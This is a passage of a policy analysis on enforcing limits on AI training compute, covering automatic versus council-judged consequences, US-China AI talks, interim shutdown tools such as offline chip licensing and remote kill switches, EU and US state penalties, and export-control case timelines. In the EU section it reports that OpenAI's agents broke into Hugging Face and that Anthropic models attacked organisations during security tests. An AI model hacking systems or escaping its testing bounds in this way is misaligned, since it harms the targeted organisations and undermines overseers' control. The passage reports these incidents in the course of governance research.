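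### Automatic consequences or judgement

If a consequence follows automatically from a finding, the accused has no time to bargain, and there is no vote for it to block. Automatic consequences also raise the chance of a response, which deterrence depends on.

An automatic rule repeats the errors of whatever triggers it. In the example of 1,000 clusters, power sensors produced a false alarm every day. If every alarm led to a challenge inspection and all the clusters were in one country, the year's 20 inspections would be used up in less than three weeks. If an inspection also required a positive result from a second, independent test, there would be about five cases a year. Inspectors could manage that number, but most of the owners would still be innocent.

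No such rule could cover hidden sites, because they have no sensors to trigger it. Governments would have to choose which buildings to inspect, and 20 inspections a year might be too few. If a government suspects 50 buildings equally and one of them hides a data centre, it has a 40% chance of inspecting the right one within a year.

Violators can also learn where the trigger is and stay just below it. A council using its judgement could notice that five suspicious cases involve the same company, even if none of them fails both tests. It could also be lenient with a university that made an obvious mistake. But the freedom to consider context also allows a powerful member to trade its vote on a violation for a concession on tariffs.

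The two approaches can be combined by making reversible steps automatic and requiring a decision for lasting ones. After two failed tests, inspectors would get access to the site and its chips could not be moved, unless the accused won a large majority of votes against these steps within 12 hours. Seizing hardware or imposing trade sanctions would require a finding of a violation, and the accuser would have to win the votes for it.

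The MIRI draft already lets the Director-General change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft doesn't give the Director-General the same power to freeze a suspected site. A 30-day freeze would last longer than the 29 days it takes 10,000 H100s to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, provided the chips stayed off. It would improve on the present rule only if Council members gave up their right to veto the freeze during those 30 days.

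The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a reversed vote to restore United Nations sanctions, and the World Trade Organization uses one outside arms control. Its rulings take effect unless every member agrees to reject them, which the winner is very unlikely to do. But appointing judges to the organisation's appeals body still required every member's agreement, so the United States could block new appointments. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a case. A government that loses can now keep a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that the body can't hear.

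The MIRI draft has the same weakness. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years and adopts the budget, so the United States or China could disable an automatic procedure by refusing to agree on either. The founding text could keep the previous Director-General and budget in place until the Council agreed on new ones.

### What the United States and China are discussing

In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The MIRI draft depends on agreement between these two countries, but their announced agenda doesn't include a limit on training compute or a procedure for violations.

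Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

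The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement after the meeting that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

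Reports differ on whether they went further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Neither source is strong, and both reports could be true if the guardrails are voluntary or apply only to the two countries.

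The incident channel could still help with enforcement. Besides accident reports, it could carry questions about a suspicious data centre, if both governments agreed to answer them by a deadline. Any procedure that starts with a complaint also needs an office that reads it promptly. OpenAI's message to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours, which is all the time the MIRI draft allows for an acknowledgement.

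IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. The United States continues to restrict China's access to chips unilaterally. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department limited remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Measures like these could serve as sanctions under a compute agreement, but the two governments would first have to agree on which violations would trigger them and what a violator must do to have them lifted.

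## Stopping the computation before a final decision

A council or court may need weeks to decide whether a training run broke the rules, and 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days. Interim measures can stop the run in the meantime, but they should be easy to undo because the evidence may still be weak.

The simplest measures, such as closing a cloud account, need no new technology, but the most technical measures depend on features that chips don't yet have. The timings below are rough estimates.

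| Measure | Who acts | How soon it works | What it needs in advance | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End cloud access | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | A contract or law that allows suspension | Yes, if the provider keeps the customer's files |
| Cut the power | Site operator, with inspectors watching | Minutes once inspectors are inside | A right of entry and a way to check that the chips stay off | Yes, within hours or days |
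| Withhold new chips and support | Chipmakers and exporting governments | At once for deliveries, months for existing chips | Export controls and few alternative suppliers | Yes, but the buyer has lost time |
| Let the chips' licences expire | Licensing authority | When the remaining allowance runs out | Chips with licensing built in | Yes, with a new licence |
| Disable the chips remotely | Whoever holds the keys | Seconds to minutes, if the command arrives | A built-in switch and a working connection | Only if the switch is designed that way |

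### Closing accounts and cutting power

A cloud provider can stop a customer's training run without entering a building or asking another government for help. It should block downloads before it stops the chips, because a customer who gets a warning can copy the partly trained model first. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the customer can restart from the last saved copy.

Governments are beginning to gain legal powers over such rentals. A new US Commerce Department rule requires licences for data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of AI computing power to companies based in China, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. The department could in principle withdraw such a licence during an investigation, although the rule concerns export controls and does not limit training compute. The rule may also need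 a stronger legal basis. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department authority to regulate these rentals.

If the developer owns the data centre, somebody has to switch off the chips on site. Asking the electricity company to cut the power may not work, because large data centres usually have backup generators. An orderly shutdown by the operator, with inspectors watching, is more reliable and less likely to destroy honest users' work. Inspectors can then seal the equipment and leave a power meter running.

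Cutting the power also stops any lawful work in the same building. Disconnecting the fast links between servers would be a narrower measure. Each server could still run a small existing model for its users, but training a large model across thousands of chips would become extremely slow.

### Chips that stay off until someone can verify them

Article VII of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted requires operators to power off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. This places the burden of proof on the operator, so a violator gains nothing by stalling an investigation.

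Verification may also fail through no fault of the operator. A laboratory with an unusual scientific program might lose its chips because nobody has developed a test for that kind of work. Since a determined violator could probably get around today's monitoring equipment, inspectors who applied Article VII strictly might have to keep most large clusters switched off.

Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They also want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips, because finer control would allow more safe uses with fewer inspections. Until that monitoring works, how much the rule disrupts safe uses depends on how much uncertainty inspectors will accept, and a rival government has an incentive to accept very little.

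### Withholding chips and support

Refusing to deliver new chips limits the violator's next run but does not affect one in progress, since the violator already has the chips it needs. Withholding spare parts and software fixes affects existing chips, but slowly, as equipment breaks down.

US lawmakers are considering a similar measure for chipmaking machines. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Match Act would require companies such as ASML to get US permission before servicing restricted machines. An earlier version would have banned the servicing. Requiring permission works better as an interim measure because the government can grant permission again without changing the law.

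### How offline licensing works

Offline licensing limits how long a chip can run without its licensing authority's consent. A typical design would work as follows.

1. At the factory, the chipmaker gives each chip an identity, a usage counter and the authority's public key. With the public key, the chip can recognise the authority's signature, but nobody can use that key to forge one.
2. The chip starts with an allowance, which may be a number of hours or operations. The counter falls as the chip works.
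3. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the authority together with the chip's identity.
4. The authority checks whether there is any reason to refuse. If there isn't, it signs a licence that contains the identity, the random number and a new allowance.
5. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature and resets the counter. The random number prevents the owner from using an old licence again.
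6. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops when the counter reaches zero.

The chip never needs an internet connection, because the owner can carry the messages on a portable drive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by Petrie that spreads the licence check over thousands of tiny circuits, each controlling a part of the chip that it needs to function, so a violator would have to defeat a great many of them. Each circuit has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

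### The remaining allowance sets the delay

Suppose an authority renews 30-day licences for 10,000 H100s on 1 March, and their owner starts a forbidden run the same day. On 3 March the authority learns of the run and refuses to renew the licences again. The chips keep working until 31 March, when the run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP. With seven-day licences, the chips would stop on 8 March, at about 2.4×10²⁴ FLOP.

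The delay is therefore longest, equal to the full allowance, when the authority decides to refuse further renewals just after granting one. The table gives the consequences for a cluster of 10,000 H100s. The last column shows what honest users would lose if the licensing office went offline for 36 hours, assuming that expiry dates are spread evenly, owners renew at the last moment, and an hour on one chip is worth $2.

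| Allowance | Longest delay after a refusal | Most compute after a refusal (FLOP) | Renewals a year | Loss from a 36-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 10²⁵ | 122,000 | $18,000 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 2.4×10²⁴ | 521,000 | $77,000 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 3.5×10²³ | 3.65 million | $480,000 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1.4×10²² | 87.6 million | $710,000 |

Computers can easily sign millions of licences, so the number of renewals matters mainly if people have to review them. If officials spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 clusters, daily renewals would take 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 full-time staff. Monthly renewals would average less than six hours a day.

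Owners could avoid many of the outage losses by renewing licences early. If they renewed with half the allowance left, a 36-hour outage would stop chips with one-day licences but none with seven-day or 30-day licences. A seven-day allowance looks like a reasonable compromise for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is too long for the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, because the same cluster would pass that limit in 2.9 days.

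The unit of the allowance also matters. If an authority calculated 30 days' worth of operations from a chip's peak speed, the allowance would last about 75 days, because a training run typically achieves about 40% of that speed. But counting operations, unlike counting hours, fixes how much compute the owner can use after a refusal, whatever the chip's speed.

### Remote disabling

A chip with a remote off switch runs until it receives a signed command to stop. The command can take effect within seconds, but a violator can block it by disconnecting the data centre from the internet. Offline licensing doesn't have that weakness, because the chip stops if no message arrives.

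The two designs also fail in opposite ways. If the licensing office breaks down, honest users eventually lose the use of their chips, whereas if the off-switch service breaks down, everyone's chips keep running, including violators'. Someone who steals the licensing key can keep forbidden chips running, while someone who steals the off-switch key can shut down other people's chips.

An off switch is suitable as an interim measure only if a later command can turn the chip back on. A switch that permanently destroys part of the chip would impose a penalty before anyone had decided the case.

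### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari classifies 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Cloud billing records, which a provider could use to identify a suspicious account, are deployable now. Customer identity checks are near-term. Petrie's form of licensing requires chips that securely count their own operations. These still need research, which in Ansari's classification means nobody has a working prototype.

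Existing chips have some of the parts. The H100 counts its operations for debugging, but Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a hostile owner because software can reach them. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to supervise everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect physically than thousands of small circuits, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much this design would slow the AI chip.

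Such chips could take too long to develop and distribute. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Had firms started when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, according to Ansari, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few firms, and a violator could buy elsewhere.

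Ansari also argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no chip can resist every attack. That standard is sensible for evidence but too low for an interim measure. Even if tampering leaves clear traces, a violator who opens the chip and removes the limit can finish the run before inspectors arrive.

Software that checks a chip's location is much further along. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers have demonstrated this on H100s.

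Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has a product called Fleet Intelligence that lets customers verify their chips' location. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use the product. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Hindustan Times, which is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts. Nvidia has not disclosed what happens to a provider that doesn't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

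### The US Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips have gone, but not a way to disable them. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. The 2025 Senate text would have required companies to report credible information that a chip had left its approved location, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* says the early bill also required the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip down or switch it off.

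A House version from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is milder. It would give the department a year from enactment to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted to countries of concern. Electronic location signals would count, but so would regular site audits or, in some cases, statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for.

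Huizenga's text explicitly does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also excludes chips inside the United States. If a check fails, the rules may require a report to the department, but the chip keeps running.

The act states that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring one. The department would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent unauthorised use, and could later require some of them. A future administration might try to use that power for licensing or remote disabling, though chipmakers would surely argue that Congress had meant to rule this out.

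The act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December, according to Eastland, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final version. Congress still had to publish that version and vote on it. Eastland's description of the act mentions location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits Huizenga's text.

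### What a wrongful shutdown costs

At $2 per chip-hour, the price assumed earlier for the run across three countries, shutting down 10,000 chips for one day costs $480,000 in lost rental value. Each extra dollar per chip-hour would add $240,000.

The purchase price gives a rough check. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 10,000 of them would cost about $312 million. Spread over four years, that is $214,000 a day before electricity, buildings and staff. So several hundred thousand dollars a day seems plausible for H100s, and newer chips would cost more.

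Rental value is a poor guide to what some owners would lose. A developer training a model can resume from a saved copy and may lose little more than the time it was stopped. A company whose chatbot goes down may permanently lose customers, and money won't solve the problem this causes for a hospital that uses the chatbot.

The total cost of mistaken shutdowns depends mostly on how much evidence the authority requires. In the earlier example, power sensors on 1,000 clusters raised about 365 false alarms a year. If every cluster had 10,000 chips and every alarm led to a one-day shutdown, the cost would be about $175 million a year. Waiting for one more independent test to confirm each alarm before a shutdown would reduce that to about $1.75 million.

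A failure of the licensing system could cost far more. If it stopped all 20.2 million chips for a day, the lost rental value would be about $970 million at the same price. Separate licensing offices with separate equipment would make such a failure less likely, but would also create more places where someone could steal a key.

### Who should hold the keys

Many governments would see an off switch controlled by a foreign power as a threat, even if that power promised to use it only against forbidden training runs. In a trade dispute or a war, the foreign power could shut down a rival's hospitals, banks and military systems along with its AI laboratories.

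Nvidia has publicly opposed remote disabling. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that kill switches would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Mujtaba reported in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that the company again denied its chips had a kill switch when it introduced its tracking software that December.

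Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, and the industry's technical objections to tracking have not held up well. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Nvidia's staff had privately told Representative Bill Foster they could implement tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, but Nvidia's later decision to require tracking makes his account easier to believe. Even if tracking is feasible, disabling chips may not be safe, because someone who stole a disabling key could stop them, whereas a stolen tracking key would reveal their location.

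Buyers may avoid chips with an off switch, whatever the real risk. Vietnam Star reports that Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that American export curbs give the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. An off switch would give buyers another reason to change suppliers, and the scheme would not cover the chips they bought afterwards.

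To guard against misuse of the power to disable chips, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring approval from several parties. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of misusing it or having it stolen. If any one of them can disable chips alone, the chance of abuse is about 9.6% a year. If three must agree, it falls to about one in 13,000 a year. The real risk would be higher, because allied governments may misuse their keys together and a single software flaw could expose all five.

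Licensing needs more care because withholding a signature stops the chip. If every renewal needed both American and Chinese signatures, either country could shut down the other's data centres by doing nothing. If three of five keyholders had to sign instead, it would take three of them to cut off an honest user or to license a violator.

An authority can also limit what it can stop. The mechanism might apply only to large clusters, or slow only the links between chips. Publishing the design of the security circuits would let buyers look for backdoors. Ansari notes that the supervising processor could be based on existing open-source designs.

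Appeals are useful only if they are fast. The shutdown could lapse after seven days unless an independent panel extended it, which would limit the loss on a 10,000-chip cluster to about $3.4 million. A violator could try to wait out the seven days by withholding records, so the panel would need the power to extend the shutdown when that happened.

Compensation would make mistaken shutdowns easier for owners to accept. In the example with one further test, a common fund would pay out about $1.75 million a year, or $1,750 per cluster. If each agency had to pay from its own budget, it might hesitate to stop a dangerous run late in the financial year. A common fund avoids this, but it also gives agencies less reason to be careful. The fund should pay only after the investigation has cleared the owner, so that violators aren't paid for the time their chips were off.

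### Chips and copies out of reach

A licensing authority can't stop chips that have no licensing mechanism, which include nearly all the chips in use today and any future ones from manufacturers that don't take part. A violator with 10,000 old H100s in a hidden building could ignore the authority. Software updates might bring some older chips into the licensing system, but the owner of a hidden site would have no reason to install them.

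If every new chip had the mechanism, the gap would narrow as old chips wore out or became too inefficient to compete. But existing unlicensed chips would become more valuable to violators during the transition. Governments would have to buy back those chips, destroy them or keep them in monitored buildings.

If the developer has already copied the model's weights, stopping the chips won't prevent someone from training a partly finished model further, or using a finished one, on chips the authority can't reach.

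## Penalties under laws now in force

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York each set a compute threshold above which developers have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. None of these laws makes it an offence to train a model above the threshold.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Applies from | Main reporting deadline | Enforcer | Largest fine |
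|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2026 | 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
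| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours for a safety incident | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

American export controls, by contrast, prohibit particular sales of chips and chipmaking technology. They have already led to large penalties, so they give a better idea of how long punishment takes.

### The European threshold

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10²³ FLOP helps identify such a model. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP matters more for enforcement. Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more compute than that is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a more strictly regulated class of models "with systemic risk". Its developer has to assess and reduce large-scale risks,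 report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, even if the model is released as open source.

A developer that stops just short of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't necessarily avoid the stricter class, because the Commission can use other criteria to put models below that threshold in that class. The Commission can also change the threshold as chips and algorithms improve.

*Article 52* gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will. The second trigger makes the notice much more useful. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the duty to the planning phase, because developers must allocate chips for a large run well in advance.

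Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 2×10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s, starting on 1 April. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, more than two weeks before the run starts. If the two-week notification period began only when the run crossed the threshold, on 30 April, the notice would be due on 14 May, about 15 days before the run finished.

The company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts training. Its notice may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the stricter duties apply if the Commission rejects that argument. If a company sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative once it finds out. A company that disagrees with a designation must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

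The Act is of little use against a secret government programme. It excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it has exemptions for research. A laboratory that trained a model for its own government and never sold it might therefore break no European rule.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases they can't settle.

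The first formal step is usually a request for information. Article 91 requires the Commission to state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify what information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Act doesn't say how long the deadline must be, so the Commission could ask for an answer within days.

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to test the model, appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, adds that access may extend to the model's weights and the computers that host it. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to Future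 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission might argue that reducing a risk can include pausing training, but it would first need an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern", and the company would probably contest that reading. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

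A fine is the last step in enforcement. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission must first find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure. These offences are easier and quicker to prove than the original violation.

### What the accused company can demand

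A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined. Its answer may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes, and it may ask for more time. The wait is shorter for corrective measures. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* reproduces the article that gives model developers the protections in an older product safety law. In that law, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) gives a company at least 10 working days to be heard, unless the matter is too urgent.

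These periods are short for a legal procedure, but a training run can finish by the time they end. Suppose that on the first day of a 29-day run, the Commission suspects that the developer should have notified it. It requests information and allows a week for the answer. It sends its preliminary findings the day after the answer arrives, which is implausibly fast, and allows the minimum of 21 days for a reply. The reply is due on day 29, as the run finishes, and the Commission still has to write its decision.

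The procedural regulation contains one faster route. The Commission may order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie infringement, one that looks proven before the company has answered. Such an order could come within days, since urgency also removes the 10-day hearing. One example in the regulation is an order keeping a model off the market, but the developer could still finish training the model and use it internally.

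The regulation also offers a way to handle secret evidence. The accused company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. A few outside lawyers and technical experts chosen by the company can normally see the whole unredacted file, but may not show it to their client. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the Commission must be told. Governments could adapt this for commercial secrets, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to trust lawyers chosen by a rival state with an informant's name.

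The Commission has five years from the day the offence ended to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, and court proceedings suspend it. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission could therefore lawfully impose a fine for a 2026 training run in 2036 or later, by which time the model would be largely obsolete.

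### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission sent its first requests within a month of its powers taking effect, but accounts differ on the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Commission, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely.

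Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to answer the requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". For some other AI products, companies may ignore a simple request. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

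The Commission soon faced a harder test after two sets of incidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and models from Anthropic, another AI developer, attacked three organisations during security tests. Officials told reporters at the end of July that both companies had informed the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, so the Commission did not have to detect the incidents itself.

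On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In October, the Commission asked the two companies for details, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU.

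By December the Commission was still studying the answers to its requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests. If the proceedings open in December, about five months will have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the 21-day period for a defence will not yet have begun.

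Some of that delay has innocent causes. The Commission couldn't use its powers before 2 August, and nobody suggested that the attacks were continuing. The legal question is also difficult, because the models were in internal testing, which the research exemption may cover. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. But a developer accused of hiding a training run could also invoke the research exemption, even if it had reported nothing.

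The Commission also has few people for the work. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, said the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. Those staff have to cover companies from several continents, at least 30 of which had already received questions about copyright. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the EU's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned of graver risks to come, including AI-designed biological weapons.

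### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents.

The heavier duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

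Because of the revenue test, a new company with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP without becoming a large developer. It would therefore avoid the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. A revenue test is poorly suited to enforcing a compute limit, because a laboratory that trains in secret has no sales and would be exempt.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped that ban and brought the text close to California's, but they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident, which is shorter than California's 15 days.

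Neither state requires advance notice of a training run. A regulator would usually learn about the model when the developer published its report or when something went wrong, too late to stop the run. The European duty to notify during planning is more useful in that respect, even though the Commission can do little with the notice while training continues.

A developer might commit several violations at once, for instance by failing to publish a framework, making a false statement and concealing an incident. In California, the penalties for these three could total $3 million. A leading laboratory would have to commit very many violations before the total became significant to it.

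### The largest fines beside revenue and training costs

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which is recent revenue projected over a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its CFO (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The comparisons below are calculated from that revenue and that cost, and are not forecasts of what any authority would impose.

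| Largest fine | Amount | Share of $20 billion revenue | Time to earn it | Compared with the $139 million run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days | 4.3 times the cost |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes | 2.2% of the cost |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 0.7% of the cost |

The European figure is somewhat too high for 2025. The law uses actual turnover in the previous financial year, and a fast-growing company earns less over the year than its latest months suggest. Growth also raises the European maximum every year, while the state maximums are fixed. The run's cost excludes staff, failed experiments and data, so the fines are even smaller relative to the full cost of a model.

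When the Commission sets a fine, it has to consider how serious the offence was and how long it lasted, and the Act requires the fine to be proportionate as well as dissuasive. The 3% maximum would therefore be hard to defend in court for a late notification that caused no harm.

Losing the European market could hurt a company more than the fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing its models there for two months would cost it about 3.3% of annual revenue, slightly more than the largest fine, and some customers wouldn't return. This threat works only against developers with European customers.

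For companies with turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than that. In the earlier example, a shell company spent $14 million renting chips to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. The maximum fine would roughly double the cost of that run, if the Commission could collect it from a company with no assets.

At the federal level, the United States has company promises instead of penalties. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press (2026) described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord sets no fine for breaking these promises. American consumer-protection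 law can treat a broken public promise as deception, but a case on that basis would need its own investigation and would probably take years.

### What completed export cases show about delay

Export controls punish people for supplying chips or technology, even if they never train a model. But investigators face problems similar to those they would face under a compute agreement, including shell companies, foreign records and firms that dispute what the rules mean. The Commerce Department can impose a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The Justice Department can seek prison sentences of up to 20 years.

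The cases below come from announcements by the two departments, company disclosures and news reports. The delays are calculated from months, so they are approximate.

| Case | Conduct | Earliest known discovery | Public action | Penalty or outcome | First offence to outcome | Discovery to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate: hard drives for Huawei | August 2020 – September 2021 | Senate report, October 2021 | Settlement, April 2023 | $300 million | 32 months | 18 months |
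| Cadence: chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | February 2015 – April 2021 | Subpoena, February 2021 | Plea agreement, July 2025 | About $140 million | 10 years 5 months | 53 months |
| Applied Materials: chipmaking equipment for SMIC | About 2021–2022 | Subpoena, August 2022 | Settlement, February 2026 | About $252 million | About 5 years | 42 months |
| TSMC and Sophgo: chips found in a Huawei product | Until 2024 | TSMC's report, October 2024 | Sophgo blacklisted, January 2025 | No announced penalty for TSMC by April 2025 | Unknown | 3 months to the blacklisting |
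| Hao Global ("Operation Gatekeeper"): Nvidia chips for China | October 2024 – May 2025 | Not public | Case unsealed, December 2025 | Guilty plea, October 2025; over $50 million in goods and cash seized | 12 months to the plea | Unknown |
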